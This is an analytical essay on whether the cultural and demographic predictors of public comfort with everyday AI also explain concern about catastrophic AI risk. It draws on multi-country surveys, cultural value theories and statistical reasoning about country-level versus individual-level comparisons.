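# Whether cultural predictors of everyday AI acceptance explain concern about catastrophic AI risk

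## Two attitudes toward AI and what it would mean for one to predict the other

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about artificial intelligence (AI) from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Many such questions concern AI that people already encounter at work or on their phones. Others concern events that have not happened, such as advanced AI escaping human control or killing everyone. Studies have linked comfort with today's AI to national culture, trust, income, age and optimism about science. Far fewer surveys show whether the same variables are associated with fear of an AI catastrophe.

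South Korea does not fit a simple link between the two attitudes. In a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, only 16% of South Koreans said they were mainly concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, at the low end of the 25 countries surveyed. Yet in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, a UK government poll of nine countries in October 2023, South Koreans were the most likely to agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.

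This doesn't show that any individual South Korean holds both views. Different people answered the two polls, about a year and a half apart, and someone can think a risk deserves priority without worrying much about it.

### What the questions measure

Everyday AI acceptance means comfort with, trust in or favourable feeling toward existing AI products and uses. Pew's question, a typical measure, asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The question is somewhat broader than the attitude, since someone can like their translation app and still answer "concerned" because of what AI may do to other people's jobs.

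General AI evaluation is a single overall judgement. The World Values Survey, an international project that gives the same questionnaire to national samples, has an item on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses the answers from 24 countries. It sorts people into favourable and unfavourable, with no middle category, and its main comparison leaves out those who had not heard of AI or did not know. A respondent who expects AI to cure diseases but also sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster therefore has to pick a side, and the answer will not show that they think disaster is possible.

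Catastrophic concern is worry that advanced AI could cause mass death, end humanity or escape human control, meaning that humans could no longer direct, correct or stop it. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

Pollsters also ask questions similar to this one. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority and grouped the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The nine-country poll borrowed its wording. People who agree may be expressing prudence more than worry. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the same statement to 2,407 US adults, after an earlier poll in which an estimated 48% of Americans expected more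 good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. A favourable general view of AI is therefore a poor guide to what people think about extinction.

Belief also differs from salience, which is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of 3,008 registered US voters said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Salience was low even among people who said extinction was likely. Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

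### Why theories of acceptance do not cover it

Much of the theory about AI attitudes is about acceptance, and Koenig (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, separates three kinds. User acceptance is willingness to use an AI system as a tool, and it depends mainly on how useful and easy to use the tool seems. Delegation acceptance is willingness to let a system act on one's behalf, as with an AI travel planner. The user can't easily check the quality of the work, so trust, transparency and the ability to make corrections matter more. Societal adoption acceptance is approval of a technology's spread through society, and it depends on how people expect the technology to affect jobs, fairness or the environment. As Flanders and Nungsari read it, the World Values Survey item is closest to this last kind.

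Catastrophic concern fits none of them well. Refusing to use a chatbot gives no protection against extinction, so usefulness and ease of use are irrelevant. Delegation comes closer, because it involves the worry that an agent will not act in its principal's interest. But Koenig treats accountability as the remedy, and accountability requires someone who can still question and sanction the system, which nobody can do once control is lost.

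Of Koenig's senses of acceptance, societal adoption is the closest to concern about catastrophic risk, and Koenig does compare AI with nuclear power and other risky technologies. But in that model, perceived risk to society is one of the causes of acceptance rather than a form of it. The two attitudes also concern different systems, so a person may approve of the spread of present-day medical software and still dread a system that nobody has built yet. A variable that predicts acceptance in any of Koenig's senses therefore may not predict concern about catastrophic risk.

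Everyday acceptance of AI and concern about catastrophic risk could be related in two broad ways. On the one-attitude account, they are opposite ends of a single attitude, so people who like AI fear it less, and whatever makes them like it more also makes them fear it less. This is plausible because someone with a general dislike of AI may well let it affect every answer on the questionnaire. On the separate-attitudes account, the two have partly different causes and can vary independently.

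Mixed feelings about AI are common. Flanders and Nungsari cite work on a general scale of AI attitudes in which positive and negative views coexisted, and in Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, a median of 41% felt equally concerned and excited. These results are some evidence against measuring attitudes on a single scale from dislike to like, although neither concerns catastrophe.

### Comparing countries and comparing people

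A predictor is a variable that is statistically associated with an attitude, whether or not it causes that attitude. A country-level analysis compares national averages, with one data point per country, while an individual-level analysis compares people, with one data point per respondent. The two sometimes give different results for attitudes toward AI.

Awareness of AI and concern about it were both higher in the high-income countries Pew Research Center surveyed than in the middle-income ones. In *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 50% of adults in 18 high-income countries had heard or read a lot about AI, and a median of 40% were more concerned than excited about it. In 18 middle-income countries, the medians were 27% and 31%. Within many countries, however, people who have heard more about AI are less concerned. In Germany, according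 to Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), 26% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing.

*Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?*, in the Hindustan Times, suggests from differences between countries that people in poorer countries may worry less about AI because they don't really know what it can entail. It adds that awareness and concern have risen together in the United States since 2022. But that trend, like the differences between countries, only compares national averages, and using differences between averages to infer differences between individuals is the ecological fallacy. The explanation might be right for some countries, but the averages can't establish it, and Pew's comparisons of people within countries mostly suggest the opposite.

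The relation between two attitudes can change sign. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people in each of three countries and asks whether they are comfortable with everyday AI and whether they worry about an AI catastrophe.

| Invented country | Comfortable with everyday AI | Worried, among the comfortable | Worried, among the uncomfortable | Worried, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 26% |
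| B | 50 of 100 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 40% |
| C | 80 of 100 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 54% |

Across countries, worry rises from 26 to 40 to 54 as comfort rises from 20 to 50 to 80. Yet within every country, comfortable people are 20 points less worried than uncomfortable ones. Both calculations are correct. Something about the countries themselves, perhaps heavy news coverage of AI in all its forms, raises both comfort and worry from A to C. A response style, meaning a habit of answering in a certain way, such as agreeing, whatever the question, could have the same effect.

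Pooling can also mislead. If the pollster combines all 300 people and ignores where they live, 38% of the comfortable and 42% of the uncomfortable are worried, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 4 points. An individual-level analysis therefore has to compare people within countries.

South Korea may be like country C. Its national figures are equally compatible with the one-attitude account being true of each South Korean and with it being false.

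### Three tests for a predictor

Whether the candidate is a cultural trait, trust, income, age or optimism about science, three questions show how much it explains.

1. The overlap test: does the predictor relate to both everyday acceptance and catastrophic concern?
2. The direction test: does it relate to them with opposite signs, as a single attitude would require?
3. The control test: does it still predict catastrophic concern among people with the same level of everyday acceptance?

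A variable that fails the overlap test may strongly predict who buys AI products without predicting who fears extinction from AI. Failing the test does not rule out a relation, however, because a small sample can hide one.

In Pew's survey, Germans who were better informed about AI were less concerned about it in daily life. If everyday concern and fear of catastrophe were a single attitude, well-informed people should also fear catastrophe less. A late-2024 YouGov poll of 1,110 US adults, reported by MarketingProfs, found the opposite. In that poll, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI may end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The comparison is rough because it sets Germans against Americans and having heard about AI against claiming to know about it, and the group claiming to know a great deal was probably small. Dreksler and colleagues'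 wider review similarly found that people who understood more about AI were often more optimistic but could be more concerned about certain risks or uses.

Suppose that 60% of young people and 30% of old people are comfortable with everyday AI, and that at any age 20% of comfortable people and 40% of uncomfortable people fear a catastrophe. Then 28% of the young and 34% of the old fear one, so older people are both less comfortable and more fearful. But controlling for comfort removes the age difference in fear. Age predicts fear only because it predicts comfort, as the one-attitude account implies. If older people were still more fearful at the same level of comfort, age would be related to catastrophic concern in some other way, which would support the separate-attitudes account.

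A single survey question measures comfort imperfectly, so two people who give the same answer may differ in how comfortable they are. Some of age's influence through comfort will therefore remain after controlling for that answer, and it will look like a separate effect of age. A small remaining association is weak evidence of a separate effect, but a large one, or one whose sign has reversed, is harder to dismiss.

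### Why a handful of countries proves little

The usual tool for comparing countries on two attitudes is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that says how far two orderings of the same countries agree. A researcher ranks the countries on each attitude, takes the difference *d* between each country's two ranks, and (if no countries tie) computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of countries. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed orderings give -1, and unrelated ones tend to fall near 0. "Near" is the trouble, because with few countries chance alone often produces large values.

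Six countries can be ranked in 720 different orders. If the two attitudes were unrelated, every order would be equally likely, and 12 of the 720 would give a rank correlation of 0.886 or more. That is a 1.7% chance, or 3.3% counting equally strong negative correlations, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The next lower possible correlation, 0.829, is not significant, because 21 orders reach or exceed it, which makes 5.8% counting both directions. A positive correlation across six countries is therefore significant only if the two rankings differ by no more than two separate swaps of countries adjacent in the rankings. The minimum significant correlation is about 0.7 with nine countries and about 0.4 with 25.

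Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 people for the nine-country poll, but a comparison of national averages has only nine data points. If the true correlation between some cultural trait and concern about catastrophic AI risk were a moderate 0.4, a study of nine countries would fail to detect it most of the time. A finding of "no significant relation" in such a study therefore provides almost no information. Statistically significant correlations from nine countries will tend to be overestimates, because only correlations of about 0.7 or more reach significance.

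Testing several predictors raises the risk of a chance finding. Researchers often compare cultures using cultural value dimensions, which score each country on shared values such as individualism. If six unrelated dimensions are tested against the same nine countries, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test by luck. Neighbouring countries also tend to share history and media, so nine countries may provide fewer than nine independent observations.

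Having only nine national averages weakens the control test most, because holding everyday acceptance constant leaves almost no data for estimating a second relation. The test needs surveys that ask the same people about both everyday AI and catastrophic AI risk.

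## What cultural theories of AI acceptance imply about fear of catastrophe

Psychologists and management scholars have proposed several reasons why people in some countries welcome AI more readily than people in others. They mostly wanted to explain reactions to products such as care robots, medical software and home assistants. Some briefly mention a fear that machines will dominate humans, but the best-known theories contain no prediction about extinction. Any claim about what these theories imply for concern about catastrophe is therefore an extrapolation from the mechanisms they propose.

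### One attitude or two

On the one-attitude account, this extra work is unnecessary, because any cultural value that lowers everyday acceptance raises catastrophic concern, whatever the mechanism.

People who see a technology as riskier tend to see it as less beneficial. The psychologists Alhakami and Slovic reported this pattern in 1994, and Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) expected to find it for AI when they compared participants in Germany and China in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*. The pattern might extend to answers about extinction, although that extrapolates from a hypothesis about risk in general.

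The one-attitude account implies not only that a cultural value should affect acceptance and concern in opposite directions, but also that the ratio of the two effects should be the same for every predictor. Let *G* be a person's general liking for AI and *X* a cultural value that affects it, so that *G* = *bX* + other causes. If acceptance is *aG* plus noise and concern is −*cG* plus noise, then a one-unit rise in *X* changes acceptance by *ab* and concern by −*cb*. The ratio of the effect on concern to the effect on acceptance is −*c*/*a*, which does not depend on *b*.

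Suppose a one-point rise in individualism lowers acceptance of AI by 10 percentage points and raises concern about catastrophe by 5. Then if a one-point rise in uncertainty avoidance lowers acceptance by 4 points, it should raise concern by 2. If it raises concern by 8 instead, uncertainty avoidance must affect concern by some route other than how much people like AI in general.

Imperfect survey questions distort this comparison less than they distort an analysis that controls for everyday acceptance. Random error in people's answers makes both effects harder to estimate but doesn't bias their ratio. The predictors must clearly affect acceptance, because dividing by an effect close to zero gives a meaningless number. Response styles can also distort the ratio by raising both measured attitudes together.

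The separate-attitudes account requires at least one cultural value to affect acceptance of AI and fear of catastrophe through different routes. Such a value might raise both, affect only one, or affect the two in a different ratio from other predictors. A study by Sindermann and colleagues, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, is an example of the second pattern. Its Chinese sample accepted AI more than its German sample did, but the two did not differ in fear of AI. However, the study measured fear of AI generally, and finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding that the more accepting sample was also more fearful.

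The separate-attitudes account is compatible with almost any result, so it is testable only if someone states in advance whether a particular value should raise or lower concern about catastrophe, and why. Cultural theories can sometimes provide that prediction and the reason for it.

### Uncertainty avoidance

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on several cultural value dimensions, starting from surveys of IBM employees. Macmillan's textbook page *Uncertainty Avoidance* quotes the question Hofstede put at the centre of the uncertainty avoidance dimension, "should we try to control the future or just let it happen?" According to Macmillan, people in high-scoring countries such as South Korea, Japan, Mexico and Greece value control highly, follow rigid rules and feel uncomfortable with unusual ideas.

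Researchers usually infer that people who dislike ambiguity should like everyday AI less, because it is new and hard to predict. Advanced AI is even more uncertain, which suggests that the same people should fear catastrophe more. Both accounts are compatible with this pattern, so finding it would not help much in choosing between them.

But the inference to fear of catastrophe is shaky. Hofstede separated uncertainty avoidance from risk avoidance. People who dislike ambiguity are bothered by open questions, and experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Such people could settle the question by deciding either that disaster is coming or that the idea is science fiction. A country with many of them might therefore have few "not sure" answers and many firm ones at both ends, an effect that would not show up in its average level of concern.

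The direction of uncertainty avoidance's effect on everyday AI acceptance is also less certain than it looks. Hofstede counted technology, along with law and religion, among the ways societies cope with uncertainty. People who dislike uncertainty may welcome software that forecasts floods or spots tumours early because it helps them predict events, but fear advanced AI because nobody can predict it. Uncertainty avoidance would then increase both acceptance of everyday AI and fear of advanced AI.

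Another problem is that uncertainty avoidance scores don't all measure the same thing. *Avoiding uncertainty in Hofstede and GLOBE* compares Hofstede's measure with the one from GLOBE, a large comparative study of culture and leadership, and concludes that one captures stress and the other a preference for rules. Stress plausibly makes people more receptive to a vague and frightening possibility. A preference for rules might do the opposite, if people who believe in rules expect governments to contain AI or don't take a danger seriously until some authority has recognised it. They might also support regulation without worrying much.

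Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, notes that Hofstede's and GLOBE's measures of uncertainty avoidance are negatively correlated despite their shared name. Replacing Hofstede's scores with GLOBE's could therefore reverse the apparent effect of uncertainty avoidance on AI attitudes, even if the survey responses stayed the same. Other scholars doubt the dimension itself. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2020), which used data on more than 50,000 people in 47 countries, started from recent studies that had exposed "serious issues" with it. Uncertainty avoidance seems the least safe of the value dimensions for predicting concern about extinction.

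### Individualism and collectivism

*How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, from the Spanish business school Esade, gives the common version of the theory. People in individualist cultures, who put more weight on personal independence, tend to see AI as a threat to their autonomy, while people in collectivist cultures, who put more weight on the groups they belong to, are likely to see it as an extension of the self.

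Brauner and colleagues apply this to Germany and China. They suggest that the German emphasis on privacy and autonomy may make people more critical of AI, while the Chinese emphasis on community and social harmony may make people more favourable, especially if they think AI serves the greater good. If so, individualism should lower everyday acceptance. It should also raise concern about catastrophe, because losing control of AI altogether would be an extreme loss of autonomy. This second prediction is an extrapolation, and the one-attitude account requires it.

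Concern about autonomy in everyday AI use differs from concern about extinction. Germans who worry about a smart speaker recording them fear that a company or government will use the AI to invade their privacy. Extinction would destroy the group as well as the individual. Someone raised to put the group first might take that more seriously than an individualist would, provided they think of humanity as their group. If they think mainly of their family or nation, they might see a race to build advanced AI as something their country needs to win.

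A collectivist who likes AI only if it serves the greater good has no reason to like an AI that might end society, so their approval of today's products is a poor guide to their view of the danger. If this reasoning is right, individualism would lower both acceptance and concern, and that pattern would support the separate-attitudes account.

A comparison of two countries can't settle the matter. Brauner and colleagues chose Germany and China because they had convenient access to participants there, and the countries also differ in other ways, such as industrial policy. Scores on cultural dimensions also hide much of the variation between people in the same country. *The 6D model of national culture*, on Geert Hofstede's website, describes its world maps of the dimensions as rough "climate maps" of culture.

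### Independent and interdependent selves

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on how people think of themselves rather than on country scores. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to change those surroundings to suit their goals. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to other people and things, and adjust to them. Few people hold either model in pure form. On this theory, people with a more independent model want control over AI, while people with a more interdependent model want connection with it and object less to an AI that acts on its own.

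The researchers first checked that their three groups differed in the expected way. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese participants pictures of a person and an environment joined by arrows of different sizes, and asked which relationship was ideal. On a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

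In the main study, 348 new participants each read about one imagined future AI, such as a system for managing the home or conserving wildlife. They rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected to it. They also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI.

| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
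| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Preferred AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |

The differences between the groups remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But the samples were fairly small, and the researchers acknowledge that the groups may have differed in ways they didn't measure, such as tolerance of ambiguity, which is close to individual-level uncertainty avoidance.

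Ge and colleagues argue that in cultures that separate people sharply from machines, AI that blurs the distinction evokes fear that machines will control and dominate humans. This fear resembles concern about loss of control, so their argument suggests that independence raises concern about catastrophe. But they offer the argument as an interpretation of American and European popular media, and their surveys included no question about fear.

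Their results support that prediction less than they first seem to. Group membership accounted for 33% of the variation in how active people wanted AI to be and 17% of the variation in the importance of connection, but only 5% of the variation in the importance of control. Control is the part of the theory that is obviously relevant to catastrophe. Chinese participants wanted control less than the others did, but their average was still well above the midpoint of the scale.

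They were also describing an ideal AI, and most people who would like an AI companion with a mind of its own presumably imagine a kind one. Thinking that a machine can have feelings and initiative may make a hostile machine easier to imagine, so an interdependent view could raise both acceptance and concern. Controlling what a household system does is also different from humanity's ability to stop AI systems that resist. Someone might happily let software run their home because they assume engineers could always switch it off.

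African Americans rated control over AI nearly as highly as European Americans did but cared more about connection with it. Across all participants, the correlation between the two ratings was only −0.24. Single questions are noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Still, these results are what we would expect if people can want both connection with AI and control over it.

### Human exceptionalism, animism and stories about robots

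Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, propose historical and religious reasons for a similar contrast. Several Eastern traditions retain elements of animism, the belief that spirits or agents inhabit the non-human world. In Shinto, for example, divinity is present in mountains and seas. Western traditions came to stress human exceptionalism, the idea that only humans in nature have minds and rights. Yam and colleagues argue that people with an animist background can treat machines as part of the world, whereas people with an exceptionalist background treat them as outsiders. Machines that match human abilities then threaten people's jobs and their sense of being special.

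On this theory, human exceptionalism lowers everyday acceptance of AI. It should also raise concern about catastrophe, because people who see humans as the rightful masters believe humans have that position to lose. Yam and colleagues come close to this claim when they trace Western stories of machines overtaking humans to exceptionalist philosophy. But they are explaining why such stories are popular, and a popular story may cause little worry.

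Exceptionalism can just as easily lead someone to dismiss the danger. If only humans have minds, a computer can't want anything and will never outthink its makers. That belief could make a person find a robot priest offensive and an AI takeover absurd. Animism could also support either attitude, since some spirits may mean harm.

The argument from stories bears more directly on catastrophe. Japanese audiences grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic android, and Doraemon, a robotic cat that helps a young boy. American audiences had *The Terminator*, in which an AI sets off a nuclear holocaust. Yam and colleagues infer that people learn what to think of machines from such portrayals. If so, friendly portrayals should raise acceptance and lower concern, and frightening ones should do the reverse.

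Both accounts also make this prediction, but the order of causes may differ. A film about killer robots might first make people afraid of a distant catastrophe and only then make them suspicious of the chatbot on their phone. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes ongoing work by Dong and colleagues on how utopian and dystopian visions of AI influence present-day attitudes, which is relevant to the order of causes.

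Contact with real machines may also help explain acceptance. People who have encountered robots often dislike them less. Yam and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, although contact can also teach people how often machines fail. Owning a robot dog teaches someone very little about whether a superhuman AI would be safe. Contact should therefore affect acceptance much more than concern about catastrophe, unless people generalise from one to the other, as the one-attitude account implies.

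Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of these mechanisms are untested and that cross-cultural findings are mixed. In one study they cite, both Japanese and American participants associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the association was only slightly weaker among the Japanese. This is a problem for the theory that animism makes people comfortable with machines, since Japan is where that effect should be clearest.

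### The Inglehart-Welzel value map

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel that places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal choice and participation.

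Flanders and Nungsari argue that whether cultural values raise or lower acceptance of AI depends on what people take AI to be. Secular, self-expressive people, supposedly the most at ease with change, may support it as rational problem-solving or distrust it as surveillance and opaque decision-making. Traditional people may see it as a threat to the moral order or the dignity of work, but they may also welcome it as a source of national strength. So the map does not predict a consistent direction even for everyday acceptance.

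Flanders and Nungsari list loss of human control among the democratic or humanistic worries that could connect values to AI attitudes. Any further link between values and catastrophic concern has to be extrapolated. Inglehart held that people who take their survival for granted can attend to other things, which may include a speculative danger decades away. If so, self-expression values should raise catastrophic concern, even where they also raise acceptance. But people who have always been safe may find extinction hard to take seriously, and they may assume that competent institutions will deal with the danger.

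Religion's effect is even harder to predict. A believer may trust that God would not let machines end the world, or may already expect the world to end and see AI as a sign of it. These beliefs vary between denominations, and a national score for how much religion matters doesn't show which ones people hold.

Because the correlations change sign between countries, they allow a demanding test of the idea that a single attitude underlies both everyday acceptance of AI and concern about catastrophe. Suppose self-expression values go with acceptance in one country and with rejection in another. If the idea is right, people with those values must be less worried about catastrophe than others in the first country and more worried in the second. If they were more worried in both, a single attitude could not explain it.

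### Expected signs

In the table below, a plus means a higher level of the predictor goes with more of the attitude, and a minus means it goes with less. The one-attitude column reverses the sign for acceptance. The separate-attitudes column gives the sign that follows from a rival mechanism. The signs alone can help choose between the accounts only in rows where these two columns differ. All signs apply to individuals, not national averages.

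| Predictor | Everyday acceptance | Catastrophic concern, one attitude | Catastrophic concern, separate attitudes | Source of the link to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance: stress | − | + | + (anxiety attaches to vague dangers) | Extrapolation |
| Uncertainty avoidance: preference for rules | − | + | − (trust that rules will contain AI) | Extrapolation |
| Individualism | − | + | − (extinction threatens the group) | Extrapolation |
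| Independent self | − (inferred from preferences for less active AI) | + | − (others find it easier to imagine AI with a will) | Ge and colleagues suggest the plus; the minus is extrapolation |
| Human exceptionalism | − | + | − (machines could never rival humans) | Yam and colleagues suggest the plus; the minus is extrapolation |
| Friendly stories about robots | + | − | − (fewer images of disaster) | Yam and colleagues, for fear of machines generally |
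| Contact with everyday machines | + (usually) | − | 0 (says little about advanced AI) | Extrapolation |
| Self-expression values | + or − | Reverse of acceptance in each country | + (security leaves room for distant worries) | Flanders and Nungsari mention loss of control; the sign is extrapolation |
| Secular-rational values | + or − | Reverse of acceptance in each country | No clear sign | Extrapolation |

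## Multi-country surveys of comfort with everyday AI and what predicts it

The expected signs for catastrophic concern matter only for predictors that relate to everyday acceptance. Several recent surveys make it possible to check which predictors do, because each measures attitudes toward everyday AI in 20 or more countries. The two largest from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

### Two surveys of 37 countries

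Between 8 February and 13 May 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries. Its results for 37 places also include the United States, which it surveyed separately, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Across all of these places, a median of 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Concern was more common in high-income countries (a median of 40%) than in middle-income ones (31%), but excitement was low in both, with medians of 14% and 13%. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

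Gallup, a US polling company, published a survey of 37 countries in September 2026, in partnership with Microsoft. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, concluded that optimism outweighed concern. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. On average, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. The three exceptions were Egypt, Palestine and the United States, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026).

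Much of the difference probably comes from how Pew and Gallup counted mixed feelings. Pew's respondents had to choose one of three options, so anyone who felt both ways equally counted for neither side. Gallup's two averages add up to 113%, so on average at least 13% of people reported both kinds of feelings and counted for both sides.

Suppose that of 100 people, 35 are mainly concerned about AI, 45 are equally concerned and excited, and 20 are mainly excited. On Pew's question, concern leads by 35 to 20. Now suppose a pollster asks the same people, whose views haven't changed, which emotions they feel about AI. If everyone in the mixed and excited groups feels curious or excited, and so do 10 of the concerned, 75 people report a positive feeling. If all the concerned feel worried, and so do 10 of the mixed group, 45 report a negative one. Positive feelings then lead by 30 points.

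This example assumes that many people who call themselves "concerned" wouldn't say they feel worried. That is a guess, but "concern" can mean little more than thinking that something needs watching. Gallup also counted curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about things they consider dangerous. GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* quotes Gallup's chief executive as saying that curiosity was the most common emotion.

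The choice of countries widened the gap. Gallup surveyed China and Vietnam, where more than 90% of respondents expected AI to improve daily life, but Pew did not. Gallup included seven high-income Western countries, which dominated its ranking of the most concerned, while Pew surveyed ten high-income countries in Europe alone.

Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI about its future impact. Crónica reports that only 12% of people in Malawi had. In a sample of 1,000, that would leave about 120 people, and percentages based on their answers would have a margin of error of about nine points.

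The two surveys are more consistent on which countries are pessimistic than on how pessimistic the world is overall. Israel was among the more optimistic countries in both, and the United States was among the more worried. Press accounts differ on one of Gallup's US figures, 36%, which Cave reports as the share who saw AI as mostly helpful and Crónica as the share who answered negatively, but Americans stand out on either reading. The order of the countries matters more for finding predictors than the overall level of pessimism.

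### Use, wealth and worry

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West." But in almost every country the heaviest users were the least anxious. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it.

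So comparing Western countries with the rest gives the opposite result from comparing people within countries, as in the invented example of countries A, B and C. Use doesn't explain the national differences very well either. Cave notes that Singapore, China and Israel, where people felt positive, have a higher proportion of daily users than the United States, but Vietnam, also positive, has a lower one (12% against 23%).

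In the US figures, worry doesn't rise or fall steadily with use, since occasional users were more worried than people who had never tried AI. Perhaps some people try it, dislike it and stop, or perhaps worried people put off using it until an employer insists. Interviewing people only once can't distinguish between these explanations. In Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, half or fewer of even the daily users trusted the information AI gave them.

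Pew Research Center found that a median of 55% in high-income countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. The medians for expecting AI to widen the gap between rich and poor were 35% and 22%. Both expectations generally rise with gross domestic product (GDP) per capita, although Singapore is an exception on jobs. Concern and excitement about AI in daily life follow GDP per capita much less closely.

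Greater uncertainty in middle-income countries probably explains only a small part of the difference. A median of 34% of people there were unsure about jobs, against 22% in high-income countries. Among people who gave a definite answer, the medians imply that about 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income countries expected fewer jobs, which narrows the gap from 19 points to about 16. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but the difference is too large to depend on it.

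GDP per capita predicts two beliefs about AI's economic effects fairly well, but it predicts the general feeling about AI in daily life rather poorly. In Pew Research Center's results, several individual predictors even seem to change direction between the two kinds of question.

| Predictor | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Expects AI to lead to fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher GDP per capita | Only weakly related | More common |
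| Older age | More common in 15 of 37 countries | Less common in a number of countries, including France, India and Sweden |
| More education and income | Less common in a number of countries | More common in many middle-income countries |
| Having heard a lot about AI | Less common in many countries | More common in around half of the countries |

Some of these reversals occur because older, less educated and less informed respondents were more often unsure about jobs, which lowers the share of them who expect losses. People who expect AI to destroy jobs do not necessarily dislike it. South Koreans were among the most likely to expect job losses and greater inequality, but at most 18% were mainly concerned, while 61% were equally concerned and excited and 21% were mainly excited.

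People's main worries about AI also differ between countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, notes that job loss was the leading concern in India and South Africa, whereas people in Japan feared system failure most. Two countries may therefore have the same level of concern about different things. Everyday attitudes toward AI evidently don't all have the same predictors, so it would be surprising if worry about extinction, which is further removed from daily life, shared all of them.

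### Excited and nervous at the same time

The polling company Ipsos asks about good and bad feelings about AI separately. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports Ipsos's survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about products and services that use AI. The share who thought the benefits exceeded the drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

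In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year while excitement also rose by 2, which suggests that the two are not opposite ends of one feeling. Stanford HAI concludes that across countries they "do not align closely" overall, although North American and European countries tended to combine low excitement with high nervousness, and China and Indonesia had the highest excitement and nervousness below 50%.

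When a survey asks people to agree or disagree with separate statements, a habit of agreeing raises the scores for both favourable and unfavourable ones. Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements of both kinds. Japanese respondents may be indifferent to AI, or they may be reluctant to agree with any strong statement. Pew's forced choice avoids this problem but doesn't show how strong each feeling is.

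Attitudes also change faster than cultures do. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. Pew found that the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 9 points in Sweden and 8 in Poland in a single year. Hofstede's country scores stay fixed between such surveys, so they can't explain these changes, though they might help explain why one country is usually more comfortable with AI than another.

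Trust in government to regulate AI also varies widely between countries. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States and a global average of 54%. Southeast Asian countries were also among the most optimistic about AI. *Pew Research Center's How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries in 2025, found that individuals who were more enthusiastic about AI were also generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

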